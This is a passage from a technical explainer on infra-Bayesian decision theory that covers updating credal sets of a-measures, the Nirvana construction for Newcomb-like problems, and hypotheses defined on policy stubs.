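An ordinary credal set is the case in which every weight is 1 and every constant is 0.

Now the agent makes an observation. Let L equal 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the utility that the agent's policy would have earned in the outcomes now excluded. The first step, the raw update, turns each pair into

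(λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The agent removes the outcomes that the evidence rules out from the distribution and adds their expected utility under its plan to the constant. For example, if the coin lands heads and the agent had planned to choose "tails" after tails, COPY has a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS has a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25.

The second step, renormalisation, puts values back on a scale where a utility of 0 in every outcome is worth 0 and a utility of 1 in every outcome is worth 1. Write E(0) and E(1) for what the set assigns to these two functions after the raw update. Each pair (λμ, b) then becomes

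(λμ, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)).

In the example, E(0) is 0.25 and E(1) is 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from both constants and then divides everything by 0.5. COPY and REVERSE HEADS both end with a weight of 1, with constants of 0.5 and 0 respectively. "Tails" is now worth 0.5 and "heads" is worth 0. These figures differ from those in the second table, but the ranking must be the same because the agent applied the same subtraction and division to every pair.

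With a single distribution, these two steps reduce to Bayes' rule. Start with (μ, 0), and write c for the expected utility of the excluded outcomes. The raw update gives (μL, c). Then E(0) = c and E(1) = c + μ(L), where μ(L) is the probability of the observation, and renormalisation gives

(μL / μ(L), 0).

This is the Bayesian posterior, which no longer contains the constant c. A Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not happen because they add the same amount to every option she has left. In a set, the constants differ between members, so they affect which member is the worst.

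Renormalisation fails if E(1) equals E(0), because the agent would have to divide by zero. This happens when nothing that follows the observation can affect the worst case. Bayes' rule fails in the same way when an observation has probability zero.

### How much the evidence counts

Updating each distribution separately has another flaw, which doesn't show up in the coin example because both payment rules give heads the same probability. Suppose a set contains two distributions, A and B, and A gives some observation a probability of 0.5 while B gives it 0.01. After the observation, Bayes' rule updates each one separately, but the two still count equally, even though A gave the observation fifty times the probability that B did.

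Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe an extreme case in which an agent learns nothing from the data. The agent starts with the set of all possible priors over some unknown quantity. If the data could have arisen whatever the quantity's value, the updated set again contains every possible distribution over it.

The weights in the a-measures record the difference between A and B. Without the constants, however, evidence against B would nearly always make B look like the worst case, because multiplying its utilities by 0.01 makes them small. The constants can correct this. The table shows the result when the agent would have earned the same utility in every outcome that the observation excludes. Here u(A) and u(B) are the expected utilities under A and B after the observation.

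| Utility elsewhere | Total under A | Total under B | Murphy picks | E(1) − E(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5u(A) | 0.01u(B) | B, unless u(A) is below 2% of u(B) | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5u(A) | 0.792 + 0.01u(B) | A, whenever u(A) is below 0.784 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.5u(A) | 0.99 + 0.01u(B) | A, whenever u(A) is below 0.98 | 0.5 |

If the agent would have done well elsewhere, it plans mainly for A, the member that predicted the observation. If it would have earned nothing elsewhere, it plans mainly for B, even though the observation was unlikely under B. In that case, the observation is the agent's only chance of earning anything under B, so an agent that wants the best guarantee has to earn as much as it can there.

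The last column is the divisor in the renormalisation. It plays the role of the observation's probability, and equals it for a single distribution. For this set, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.5, depending on what the agent would have earned if it had observed something else. Appel and Kosoy interpret it as a measure of how much the agent has at stake in its current situation.

The divisor also determines how an agent with several weighted hypotheses shifts weight between them. In Appel and Kosoy's counterpart of Bayes' theorem, the agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its prior weight by its divisor and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the set containing A and B and to a single distribution that gives the observation a probability of 0.1. If the agent would have earned 0.8 elsewhere, the odds after the observation are about 4 to 1 in favour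 of the set. If it would have earned nothing, they are 10 to 1 against the set. A hypothesis under which the agent's choices no longer matter has a divisor of zero, so it drops out.

### Beliefs that depend on what the agent wants

A Bayesian's utilities don't affect how she updates her beliefs. Two scientists who share a prior and see the same data reach the same posterior, even if one hopes a drug works and the other hopes it fails. Two infra-Bayesians in that position may end up with different sets, because the constants depend on their utilities and on what each would have done if the data had come out differently.

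*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) states the usual assumption that outcomes outside the observed event have no bearing on later preferences, which depend only on the event and the initial preferences. Infra-Bayesianism drops this assumption. Its raw update reduces everything the agent knew about the excluded outcomes to one number, so the agent can't easily change its goals halfway. An agent that may later change its goals has to keep a copy of its original beliefs.

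This counts against the theory only to the extent that a maximin agent could avoid it, and Hanany and Klibanoff show that a consistent one can't. They keep ordinary probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set. Which distributions they update must depend on the decision, as we can see by adding a third option to the urn game, a hedge that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red. The best plan is still to choose black when yellow pays nothing and red when yellow pays 1. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent will stick to black in the first case only if the probability of black is at least 19/36, and to red in the second only if it is at most 17/36. No single set of updated probabilities meets both conditions.

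Lim and Park show that a minimax plan stays optimal if the agent takes Murphy's equilibrium strategy as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. This prior changes with the decision, as does the pessimistic prior for the bets on the bits. In the urn game with the hedge, the agent would have to expect fewer than 36 red balls when yellow pays nothing and more than 44 when yellow pays 1, although the urn is the same. An infra-Bayesian agent can at least start both games with the same beliefs about the urn.

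An older result shows why the constants are useful here. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied update rules that fix a payoff for the event that did not happen and then compare the remaining options, as the raw update does with g. Wang (2003) reports their finding for Choquet expected utility, a model that replaces the credal set with a single non-additive probability. The updated preferences fit this model only if the rule assumes that the event that did not happen would have yielded either the best or the worst possible payoff. The constant in an a-measure can instead record whatever the agent's plan would have earned in that event.

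Some economists would rather give up dynamic consistency. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defends an agent that uses the evidence to discard implausible priors and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Such an agent sometimes reverses its plans, but it can justify this by what it has learned about which priors to take seriously. The infra-Bayesian reply is that an agent can learn this without reversing its plans, as it does when it plans mainly for A. The paper's rule forces reversals because it also assumes that excluded outcomes are irrelevant, and the disagreement is about that assumption.

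Lim and Park's examples show why the assumption appeals to people. A drug regulator with a published approval rule may see trial data that meets every condition and still want to reject the drug. The regulator may not be persuaded that approval was part of the best overall plan, if that judgment depends on what the plan would have done with data that never appeared. An embedded agent has a stronger reason to stick to such a plan, because a predictor may already have responded to it. But the coin example contains no predictor, and the only reason to stick to the plan there is the guarantee that the agent wanted at the start.

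The dependence also makes updating more work. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) describes its consistent algorithms as easy to implement, even though they must account for the available options or the original plan. The infra-Bayesian rule needs the expected utility of every branch the agent leaves behind. This takes one multiplication in the coin example, but in a long interaction it means evaluating a policy over histories that never happened, and the update rule does not make that evaluation any easier.

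### When two sets are the same belief

Different sets of a-measures can lead to the same choices because the agent uses a set B only to compute E_B(f). Two sets count as the same belief if they assign the same value to every f with utilities between 0 and 1.

Adding a pair to the set changes nothing if the set already contains a pair that is worth no more, whatever f is. Raising the constant of an existing pair produces such an addition, and so does moving weight from its measure into its constant. For example, (0.8μ, 0.2) is never worth less than (μ, 0), because 0.8u + 0.2 is at least u for any utility u up to 1. Adding (−0.2μ, 0.2) to (μ, 0) gives (0.8μ, 0.2), but the measure in the added term is negative. Appel and Kosoy call such a term a signed a-measure, or sa-measure. Its measure may have negative parts as long as the constant is at least as large as their total size. Adding an sa-measure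 to a pair never lowers the pair's value.

The upper completion of a set contains every pair formed by adding an sa-measure to one of the set's members. The minimal points are the members that cannot be formed this way from any other member. Appel and Kosoy prove that two closed, convex sets represent the same belief exactly when they have the same minimal points, or equivalently the same upper completion.

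In the last row of the table about A and B, the two assign the same distribution ν to what follows the observation. After renormalisation, A becomes (ν, 0) and B becomes (0.02ν, 0.98). B's pair is A's with 0.98 of the weight moved into the constant, so it is not minimal, and the set represents the same belief as ν alone.

The theory replaces the probability distribution with an infradistribution. This is a non-empty, closed, convex and upper-complete set that satisfies the normalisation conditions E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 and a technical continuity condition. Its minimal points must be ordinary a-measures, so negative measures appear only in redundant pairs. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues stores only the minimal points that are not averages of others. The raw update is linear, so it moves these corner points without creating new ones.

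The same belief can also be written as a function h that assigns a value h(f) to every continuous payoff function f. Appel and Kosoy prove that each infradistribution corresponds to exactly one such function, a result they call Legendre-Fenchel duality. The function must be continuous, never decrease when payoffs rise, and satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. It must also be concave, meaning that an average of two payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler made this preference for hedging an axiom. An ordinary probability distribution also meets these conditions, but its expectation is linear, so hedging gains nothing.

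Written in terms of h, the whole update is one formula:

h(f | L) = [ h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ] / [ h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g) ].

This update rule makes the agent dynamically consistent. The first term in the numerator is the value, before any evidence, of a plan that earns f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. No other term depends on f. So as long as the denominator is not zero, the agent ranks its remaining options after the observation exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans before it.

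## How can a hypothesis depend on the agent's own policy?

In an ordinary environment, what happens next depends only on the history and the agent's latest action, so such an environment cannot represent a predictor that responds to the whole policy. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy noted that a reinforcement learner cannot directly represent the hypothesis that Omega will predict what it does. It can only form hypotheses about which observations follow which actions.

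Murphy offers a way around this, because he sees the agent's policy before he chooses an environment. Appel and Kosoy add an imaginary outcome, Nirvana, which stops Murphy from choosing an environment that contains a wrong prediction.

### Writing policies into environments

The construction starts with a policy-dependent environment ν, which gives each observation o a probability ν(o | π, h, a) that depends on the policy π as well as the history h and the action a.

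1. For each deterministic policy ρ, write ρ into the policy slot. The result is an environment e_ρ that gives o the probability ν(o | ρ, h, a). It takes only a history and an action, and it responds as if the agent had policy ρ, whatever the agent's policy really is.
2. Add a rule to each e_ρ. If the agent's action after a history h differs from ρ(h), the next observation is Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward.
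3. Put all these environments into one set and let Murphy choose from it.

The value of a policy π is then its lowest expected utility over all the written policies ρ:

V(π) = min over ρ of E[U(π) in e_ρ].

If Murphy picks e_π, the environment with π written in, the agent never contradicts the written policy and gets the expected utility π would get in ν. If he picks any other e_ρ, and π and ρ prescribe different actions in a situation that has some chance of arising, the agent has some chance of reaching Nirvana, which makes its expected utility infinite. Murphy wants to minimize that utility, so he picks the environment whose written policy matches the agent's. V(π) therefore equals the expected utility of π in ν, and the agent chooses the policy that does best when the predictor predicts it correctly.

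This argument does not cover the case where π and ρ differ only in situations that never arise in e_ρ. In the job interview, for example, an interviewer who wrongly expects theft never lets the candidate in, so the candidate cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Murphy can choose such a mismatch without risking Nirvana, which limits the problems the construction can represent.

In a repeated game, the agent may change its behaviour between rounds. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* handles this by making the written policy part of the hidden state of the world and letting Murphy choose a new policy at the start of each round. The paper also replaces Nirvana with missing probability, but it matches the written policy to the agent's behaviour in the same way.

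### Newcomb's problem as a table

The agent observes nothing before it chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing, so it has only two policies and Murphy has two environments to choose from. The opaque box is full in the environment with one-boxing written in and empty in the other.

| Agent's policy | One-boxing written in | Two-boxing written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
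| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth the smaller of $1,000,000 and Nirvana, and two-boxing is worth the smaller of Nirvana and $1,000. The agent takes one box.

The worst-case rule alone would not give this result. Without Nirvana, one-boxing with an empty box pays nothing, and two-boxing with a full box pays $1,001,000. The worst cases are then $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. Gelb's version of the problem doesn't assign a loss to receiving $1,001,000, because that outcome never occurs in it.

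The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, so that ν fills the box with probability 0.99 for a one-boxer and 0.01 for a two-boxer. The predictor's errors are part of ν and don't lead to Nirvana, which depends only on whether the agent's action agrees with the written policy. Murphy still has to match the written policy to the agent's action, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

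The agent can also doubt that anyone is predicting it. It then gives weight w to the hypothesis in the table and 1 − w to a vaguer one, in which the box may be full or empty whatever the agent does. Under the vaguer hypothesis, Murphy always leaves the box empty, so one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Overall, one-boxing is worth w × $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever w is above 0.1%.

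Newcomb's problem is a fairly easy test of the construction. Gelb points out that the finished hypothesis is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. A Bayesian who played repeatedly would also learn to take one box if her hypotheses allowed the total to depend on her action. The construction is more useful when the prediction affects something the agent sees before it acts, because in an ordinary environment a later action can't change the probability of an earlier observation.

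### Belief functions

A set of environments contains detail that no policy could reveal. Appel and Kosoy show this with an agent that takes one action, 0 or 1, and then sees one outcome, also 0 or 1. The table lists the four deterministic environments.

| Environment | Outcome after action 0 | Outcome after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 |

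Suppose a hypothesis consists of "always 0" and "always 1". Adding "copy" makes no difference, because an agent that takes action 0 can't tell it from "always 0", and one that takes action 1 can't tell it from "always 1". For each action, Murphy could already produce either outcome, so the extra option doesn't help him.

Two sets can be equivalent without sharing a member. The hypothesis made up of "copy" and "reverse" appears to describe a world in which the action determines the outcome in an unknown way, while the one made up of "always 0" and "always 1" appears to describe a world in which the action has no effect. But both allow either outcome after each action, so they are equivalent for an agent that acts once and plans for the worst.

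Appel and Kosoy therefore take as basic a belief function Θ, which maps each policy π to the set Θ(π) of a-measures over histories that the hypothesis allows under π. Gelb calls a map of this kind a law. The agent evaluates π at the minimum over Θ(π), so two hypotheses with the same belief function always lead to the same choice. Θ returns sets of a-measures instead of distributions because the agent needs the weights and constants when it updates. The full definition also covers partial policies, so a hypothesis can be specified through finite policy stubs.

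Any set of environments produces a belief function. Its value at a policy π is the set of distributions over histories that π produces in those environments, together with their averages and limits. But some belief functions don't come from any set of ordinary environments. For instance, a belief function for the job interview can assign "hired" a probability of one under an honest policy and zero under a thieving one. The two policies act identically until the hiring decision, so each ordinary environment must give "hired" the same probability under both.

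A belief function can therefore express policy dependence without Nirvana. Nirvana is useful for translating such a function into environments that respond to one action at a time, the form that learning theory and most algorithms use.

### Infinite reward, or the maximum reward forever

Appel and Kosoy offer two ways of valuing Nirvana. One is to give it infinite reward, which makes the argument about Murphy simple because any positive probability of Nirvana outweighs every finite loss. The agent can avoid calculating with infinity by deleting every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability and taking the minimum over the rest.

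Giving Nirvana infinite reward complicates the surrounding mathematics, which assumes utilities between 0 and 1. The theory's signed measures rely on a constant to offset any negative part, but no constant can offset a negative amount of infinite reward. A measure with a negative part on Nirvana would be worth minus infinity, so Murphy would always choose it. The 2020 theory therefore forbids such measures and needs special provisions for Nirvana in many of its definitions. To close the gap left by situations that never arise, Appel and Kosoy also allow Nirvana to have a probability that counts as more than zero but is smaller than any positive real number.

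The alternative is to give the agent the maximum reward of 1 in every round from then on. This keeps all utilities between 0 and 1, so the ordinary definitions apply, and the theory connects more easily with results about learning. But Murphy may now accept some risk of Nirvana if a wrong prediction hurts the agent enough in the meantime.

Suppose that the agent earns 0.8 per round when the written policy matches its own. If Murphy chooses a mismatch, it earns 0.2 per round until it contradicts the written policy, which has a 1% chance of happening in each round. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further round, and scale the total so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1. If Murphy chooses the mismatch in every round, the agent's value W satisfies

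W = 0.01 + 0.99 × [(1 − γ) × 0.2 + γW].

With γ = 0.99, W is about 0.60, which is below 0.8, so Murphy prefers the wrong prediction and the construction fails. With γ = 0.999, W is about 0.93, and Murphy again matches the agent's policy. An infinite reward would make him match it in both cases. The finite version works only if the agent is patient and the contradictions are neither too rare nor too far in the future, so it covers fewer decision problems.

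The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem either way, because a mismatch in that problem leads to Nirvana with certainty. If $1,001,000 corresponds to a utility of 1, one-boxing is worth 0.999 (the smaller of 0.999 and 1) and two-boxing is worth 0.001 (the smaller of 1 and 0.001).

### Why the agent's policy is deterministic

If Nirvana has infinite value, an agent that can randomise could exploit it. Suppose the agent plans to one-box with probability one half and to two-box otherwise. Whichever policy Murphy writes into the environment, the agent has a 50% chance of contradicting it, so the plan has infinite expected utility in both environments. The agent would therefore prefer this plan to one-boxing for certain, which earns a million. Writing randomised policies into the environments as well would not help, because neither action contradicts a policy that gives both of them a positive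 probability.

Appel and Kosoy's other reason, which does not depend on Nirvana, is that an embedded agent may have no private and reliable source of random bits. The agent consults a device in the environment and then follows a deterministic rule, so any flaws in the device become part of the hypothesis.

This allows for many kinds of flawed device. The agent may not have a coin with it, or it may be a nanobot with room only for a fast, insecure random number generator. A generator may produce too many zeros in a strong magnetic field, or heat up when the agent enters certain numbers. A mind-reader might see the agent's odds but not the result of the toss.

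The Death in Damascus problem shows what difference this makes. Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will go to and waits for him there. A traveller without a coin always meets Death. With a fair coin that Death cannot read, he can let the toss decide and survive half the time. If the coin may favour either side by up to 70 to 30, his guaranteed chance of survival drops to 30%, because Murphy can choose the bias and Death waits in the more likely city. If Death may be able to read the coin, the guarantee is zero. In all three cases with a coin, the traveller follows the same deterministic policy of tossing it and going to Damascus on heads and Aleppo on tails. A theory with randomised policies would give him the 50% automatically.

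### Is Nirvana just a trick?

Newcomb's problem doesn't include an infinite reward. The construction seems to get the right answer by giving the agent a false belief about what happens when a prediction fails, chosen because it leads to one-boxing. Kosoy told Filan that she had first introduced the idea as "a kind of ad hoc thing", and he later said that the infinite utility seemed like a hack.

Her defence was that the belief is consistent with everything the agent will observe. If the predictor never fails, the agent never contradicts a prediction and so never finds out that there is no Nirvana. But this consistency doesn't justify the belief. A belief that failed predictions bring a small fine would be just as consistent with the evidence, and it would lead the agent to take both boxes.

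A better defence is that Nirvana's value serves only to rule out one of Murphy's options and does not express anything the agent wants. The value that does this depends on the agent's decision rule, because it must be one the rule will never select. An agent that judged each policy by its best case would have to treat a failed prediction as infinitely bad, and it would then make the same choice in Newcomb's problem as a worst-case agent that treats a failed prediction as infinitely good. If the worst-case agent treated it as infinitely bad instead, Murphy would always make the prediction fail, and every policy would be worth minus infinity.

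Kosoy also described to Filan a version in which contradicting the prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, so the modeller no longer has to add the infinite reward by hand. Filan found this a more natural way to express that something is impossible. But the modeller still has to insert the empty set wherever action and prediction disagree, so one could object that this only renames the same trick.

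### Translating a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one

Appel gave a fuller answer in 2021, arguing that nobody needs to insert anything. He distinguishes two kinds of hypothesis. A third-person hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent and what it does, and has no input for an action. A first-person hypothesis describes what follows from each action or policy the agent might choose. An agent needs a first-person hypothesis to make a decision, but a description of a world that contains the agent is naturally third-person.

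To translate the third-person hypothesis, the agent takes each of its possible actions and updates the hypothesis on the statement "this is what I do". The update rule needs a utility g for the outcomes that the new information excludes. When the agent updates on an observation, g comes from its plan. When it updates on its own action, what would have happened if it had acted differently no longer matters, so g has to come from somewhere else.

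Appel considers the two simplest choices, 0 and 1. With g = 0, the possibilities that gave the action the lowest probability tend to determine the worst case, as happened with the unlikely distribution B when the agent would have earned nothing elsewhere. With g = 1, the possibilities that gave the action the highest probability tend to determine it, which is closer to what an update should do. In the notation of the update rule, with L equal to 1 for outcomes that include the action and 0 for the others, a payoff function f then has the value

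h(Lf + (1 − L) × 1).

Every outcome in which the agent does something else counts as having maximal utility. This is the Nirvana rule.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the translation. The third-person hypothesis allows two histories. In one, Omega expects one-boxing, and the agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000. In the other, Omega expects two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes and receives $1,000. The agent assigns no probabilities to these histories. If it updates on "I take one box", the one-boxing history keeps its value of 0.999 and the other gets a value of 1, so the minimum is 0.999. If it updates on "I take both boxes", the values are 1 and 0.001, so the minimum is 0.001. These are the same numbers as in the table with a finite Nirvana, but getting them this way doesn't require writing a policy into an environment or adding a rule about contradictions.

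The choice of g = 1 also has a justification independent of how the update behaves. Appel proves that setting g = 1 is equivalent to keeping every history consistent with the action and replacing every other history with a contradiction. If utilities have no upper limit, a contradiction is the empty set, which has infinite value. If they lie between 0 and 1, it is the pair (0, 1), with no measure and a constant of 1, which every infradistribution contains because the agent can move all of a distribution's weight into the constant. The two values given to Nirvana, infinity and 1, are therefore the values of a contradiction on these two utility scales. Appel attributes some of the 2020 theory's complications to combining the infinite value with utilities limited to 1.

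### How much the translation explains

The translation shows that Nirvana's value follows from the worst-case rule and the decision to treat an action as information about the world, so it wasn't simply made up to get one-boxing. A similar idea appears in modal decision theory, in which an agent reasons by formal proof and takes an action if it can prove that it won't take that action.

That comparison raises the danger that an agent that treats contradictions as maximally good will want to do whatever it is sure it won't do. Appel examines this with the Cosmic Ray problem, in which going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5. A cosmic ray could flip the agent's decision and damage its later reasoning, for a total utility of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left and believes that it would go right only because of a ray. An evidential agent goes left because going right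 would be strong evidence of a ray, and so its forecast comes true. The table gives the results of the translation for three ways of writing the hypothesis.

| Distributions in the third-person hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: 99.9% left with no ray, 0.1% right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two: certainly left with no ray, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
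| Two: the agent intends left or intends right, and a ray flips either choice 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The agent in the first row goes right for a bad reason, since going right is worth 0.999 only because the agent was almost certain not to do it. By the same reasoning, it might launch a missile because it was sure that it wouldn't. To fix this, Appel proposes including, for each action, at least one distribution in which the agent probably takes that action, as in the other two rows. He argues that this uncertainty is appropriate because the agent can look at any forecast of its own behaviour and then do something else.

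The remedy is sensible, but it means the translation leads to good actions only if the third-person hypothesis has the right form. The second and third rows both have this form but lead to different actions because they describe different worlds. In the second, choosing to go right causes the ray, while in the third, rays are rare accidents. The actions should differ, but the modeller or the learning process has to determine which description is correct.

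The same applies to Newcomb's problem, where the hypothesis contained only the two histories in which Omega is right. If it also contains the two in which Omega is wrong, one-boxing can pay nothing and two-boxing pays at least $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes even though it uses the same translation. A causal decision theorist can agree that the two extra histories never occur and still insist on including them, because the boxes are already closed and the agent can still choose either option. Appel's derivation shows how an agent should act once it treats a failed prediction as impossible, but causal theorists and their opponents already disagreed about whether to treat it that way.

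## Why are hypotheses defined on policy stubs?

When an interaction never ends, a policy is infinite, because it fixes an action after infinitely many histories. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy also gave their belief functions values on unfinished policies, including policy stubs, which are undefined everywhere beyond some finite time. A belief function's values on stubs determine its values on full policies, and vice versa, so stubs don't let a hypothesis express anything new. But because stubs are finite, Appel and Kosoy can add Nirvana to a hypothesis one step at a time, and can list the stubs and go through them in order in their proofs. Later versions of the theory don't use stubs.

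### Policies as trees

Suppose an agent presses a button or waits, then sees whether a lamp is on or off, and does this twice. The possible histories form a tree of alternating actions and observations. A policy selects a part of this tree that keeps one action wherever the agent has to act and both observations that could follow.

A partial policy may stop giving actions after some histories. If it gives an action after a history, it must also give the agent's earlier actions in that history. A partial policy that covers "press, on" therefore starts with pressing and cannot also cover "wait, on". The empty policy gives no actions, and a full policy cannot be extended. In an endless interaction, a partial policy that continues forever along some branches and stops along others is neither a stub nor a full policy.

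The lamp game has 19 stubs, leaving Nirvana aside:

| Where the stub gives an action | Number of stubs | Outcomes of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 1 |
| At the start only | 2 | 2 |
| At the start and after one of the two observations | 8 | 3 |
| At the start and after both observations | 8 | 4 |

The eight stubs in the last row are also the full policies, because this game ends after two steps. A rule covering every history would choose an action at the start and after each of four possible first rounds, so there are 32 such rules. Each stub represents four of them, which differ only in what the agent would do after a first action it never takes.

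One partial policy extends another if it gives the same actions wherever the other is defined. "Press, then wait if the lamp is on" extends "press", and it has two full extensions, one for each action after "off". It is compatible with "press, then press if the lamp is off", and together they make a full policy. The same partial policy is not compatible with "press, then press if the lamp is on", and the largest partial policy that both extend is "press". Every partial policy extends the empty one.

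Appel and Kosoy also define the distance between two partial policies as γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history after which the policies differ, either because they give different actions or because only one gives an action. Policies with different first actions are at distance 1. With γ = 0.9, two policies that first differ after 50 rounds are about 0.005 apart. Cutting off a policy after n rounds gives a stub within γⁿ of it, so every policy has stubs arbitrarily close to it.

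### Outcomes and projections

The outcomes of a partial policy are the histories at which an agent following it runs out of instructions, plus any infinite histories in which it never does. The empty policy has one outcome, the history in which nothing has happened yet. An agent that follows a partial policy always experiences exactly one of its outcomes, so an environment and a partial policy together determine a probability distribution over the outcomes.

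Let P be the full policy "press, then wait if the lamp is on and press if it is off". Each outcome of P begins with exactly one outcome of any stub that P extends. Projection replaces each outcome of P with that shorter outcome and adds up the probabilities of those that become the same.

| Outcome of P | Probability | Projected to "press, then wait if on" | Projected to "press" |
|---|---|---|---|
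| press, on, wait, on | 0.5 | unchanged | press, on |
| press, on, wait, off | 0.2 | unchanged | press, on |
| press, off, press, on | 0.1 | press, off | press, off |
| press, off, press, off | 0.2 | press, off | press, off |

The projection to the middle stub has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The projection to "press" has probabilities of 0.7 for "on" and 0.3 for "off", whether it is done directly or through the middle stub. Projecting an a-measure leaves its total weight and its constant unchanged.

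An ordinary environment gives a distribution for every partial policy, and each distribution is the projection of the distribution for any longer policy that extends the partial one. Appel and Kosoy point out that, conversely, any family of distributions that fit together in this way comes from an environment. A belief function replaces each distribution in the family with a set of a-measures.

### How the sets fit together

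The relation between longer and shorter policies is less simple with credal sets. In the job interview problem, an honest policy gets the candidate hired and a thieving one gets him rejected. Both extend the stub "apply". Their projections give "hired" probabilities of 1 and 0, and averaging the two projections gives every probability in between. A candidate who has decided only to apply therefore has a credal set that runs from 0 to 1, because his chances depend on a decision he has not yet made. An ordinary environment would give the stub a single probability.

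Appel and Kosoy's consistency condition makes this relation general. Write pr for projection and σ ≤ ρ if ρ extends σ or is equal to it. For every partial policy ρ, the set Θ(ρ) must satisfy two equations:

Θ(ρ) = { m : pr(m) is in Θ(σ) for every stub σ ≤ ρ }

Θ(ρ) = the closed convex hull of { pr(m) : m is in Θ(π) for some full policy π ≥ ρ }

Here m is an a-measure over the policy's outcomes. The closed convex hull of a collection consists of its members, their averages and all limits of these.

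The first equation means that a longer policy cannot allow something that a shorter one excludes. If Θ("press") allows "on" a chance of at most 0.6, then Θ(P) cannot contain the distribution in the table, which gives "on" a chance of 0.7. The second equation uses the full policies to limit what a shorter one can allow. If no full policy that begins with "press" allows "on" a chance above 0.7, then Θ("press") cannot contain a distribution that gives it 0.9.

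The first equation also determines what happens in the limit. In an endless version of the game, a hypothesis might say that the lamp will eventually come on. Any finite number of rounds with the lamp off is compatible with this, so the set for every stub allows the lamp to have been off throughout. The full policy's set must then include the history in which the lamp never comes on, and the hypothesis no longer excludes anything. The hypothesis that the lamp comes on within a hundred rounds does not have this problem, because a hundred rounds with the lamp off would contradict it. In general, a hypothesis defined on stubs can rule out a history only if some finite part of that history contradicts the hypothesis.

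### The remaining conditions

Appel and Kosoy call a belief function a hypothesis if it satisfies nine conditions, including consistency. Several carry over from infradistributions. Each set must be closed and convex, and its Nirvana-free part must be upper-complete. The weights and constants of the minimal points must also stay below a single bound shared by all partial policies.

Normalisation has to apply to the belief function as a whole. Suppose that under one policy, a constant utility of 0 has value 0, a constant utility of 1 has value 0.4, and the agent's actual utility function has value 0.3. Under a second policy, these values are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the second policy is better. If the agent rescaled each policy's set separately to run from 0 to 1, the first policy's value would become 0.75 and it would rank above the second. The 2020 rule uses the same shift and scale for all policies,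 chosen so that the lowest value of constant 0 across policies becomes 0 and the highest value of constant 1 becomes 1. In 2021 Appel replaced the highest value with the lowest there too, and wrote that he no longer knew why he had chosen the earlier rule.

Two of the conditions concern Nirvana. The first is that every set must contain at least one a-measure that gives Nirvana no probability, since otherwise some policy would be worth infinity and the agent would pursue it regardless of everything else. The second applies to the corner points of a stub's set, meaning minimal points that are not averages of others. Any Nirvana-free corner point must be the projection of a Nirvana-free a-measure for some full policy. This rules out options for Murphy that seem free of Nirvana over a few rounds but lead there later whatever the agent does.

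The last condition, continuity, requires that two policies that differ only at a very late time have nearly the same Nirvana-free sets, once the unbounded parts added by upper completion are cut off. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. The condition allows an Omega that fills the box when it predicts one-boxing for the next hundred rounds. It also allows an Omega that looks at the entire policy, as long as changes to the policy in distant rounds have only a small effect on what happens now. It excludes an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because two-boxing once in round one million would then empty the box in round one.

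### Rebuilding a belief function

The two consistency equations can also be used to construct Θ when only some of its sets are specified. The first extends Θ from the stubs to all other partial policies, including the full ones, and the second extends it from the full policies to the partial policies below them. Appel and Kosoy's Isomorphism Theorem shows that either construction produces a hypothesis if the starting sets satisfy suitable versions of the conditions. Going from stubs to full policies and back returns the original sets, as does going from full policies to stubs and back.

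Continuity is essential here, as the Omega that rewards only eternal one-boxing shows. However many rounds of one-boxing a stub prescribes, some of its full extensions one-box forever and others eventually stop, so the stub's set allows the box to have been either full or empty so far. The first equation then gives the policy of always one-boxing a history in which every box is empty, although Omega would have filled every one. No stub is long enough to exclude that history. But if Omega looks only a hundred rounds ahead, a stub of 101 rounds determines what is in the first box.

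In practice, it is usually easier to start with full policies, since a decision problem normally specifies what happens under each one. If the sets are Nirvana-free, a modeller only has to check that they are non-empty and continuous, that their minimal points are bounded, and that normalisation does not divide by zero. Adding averages, limits and redundant points then satisfies the remaining conditions. This shifts and scales every policy's value by the same amounts, so it does not affect the agent's choice.

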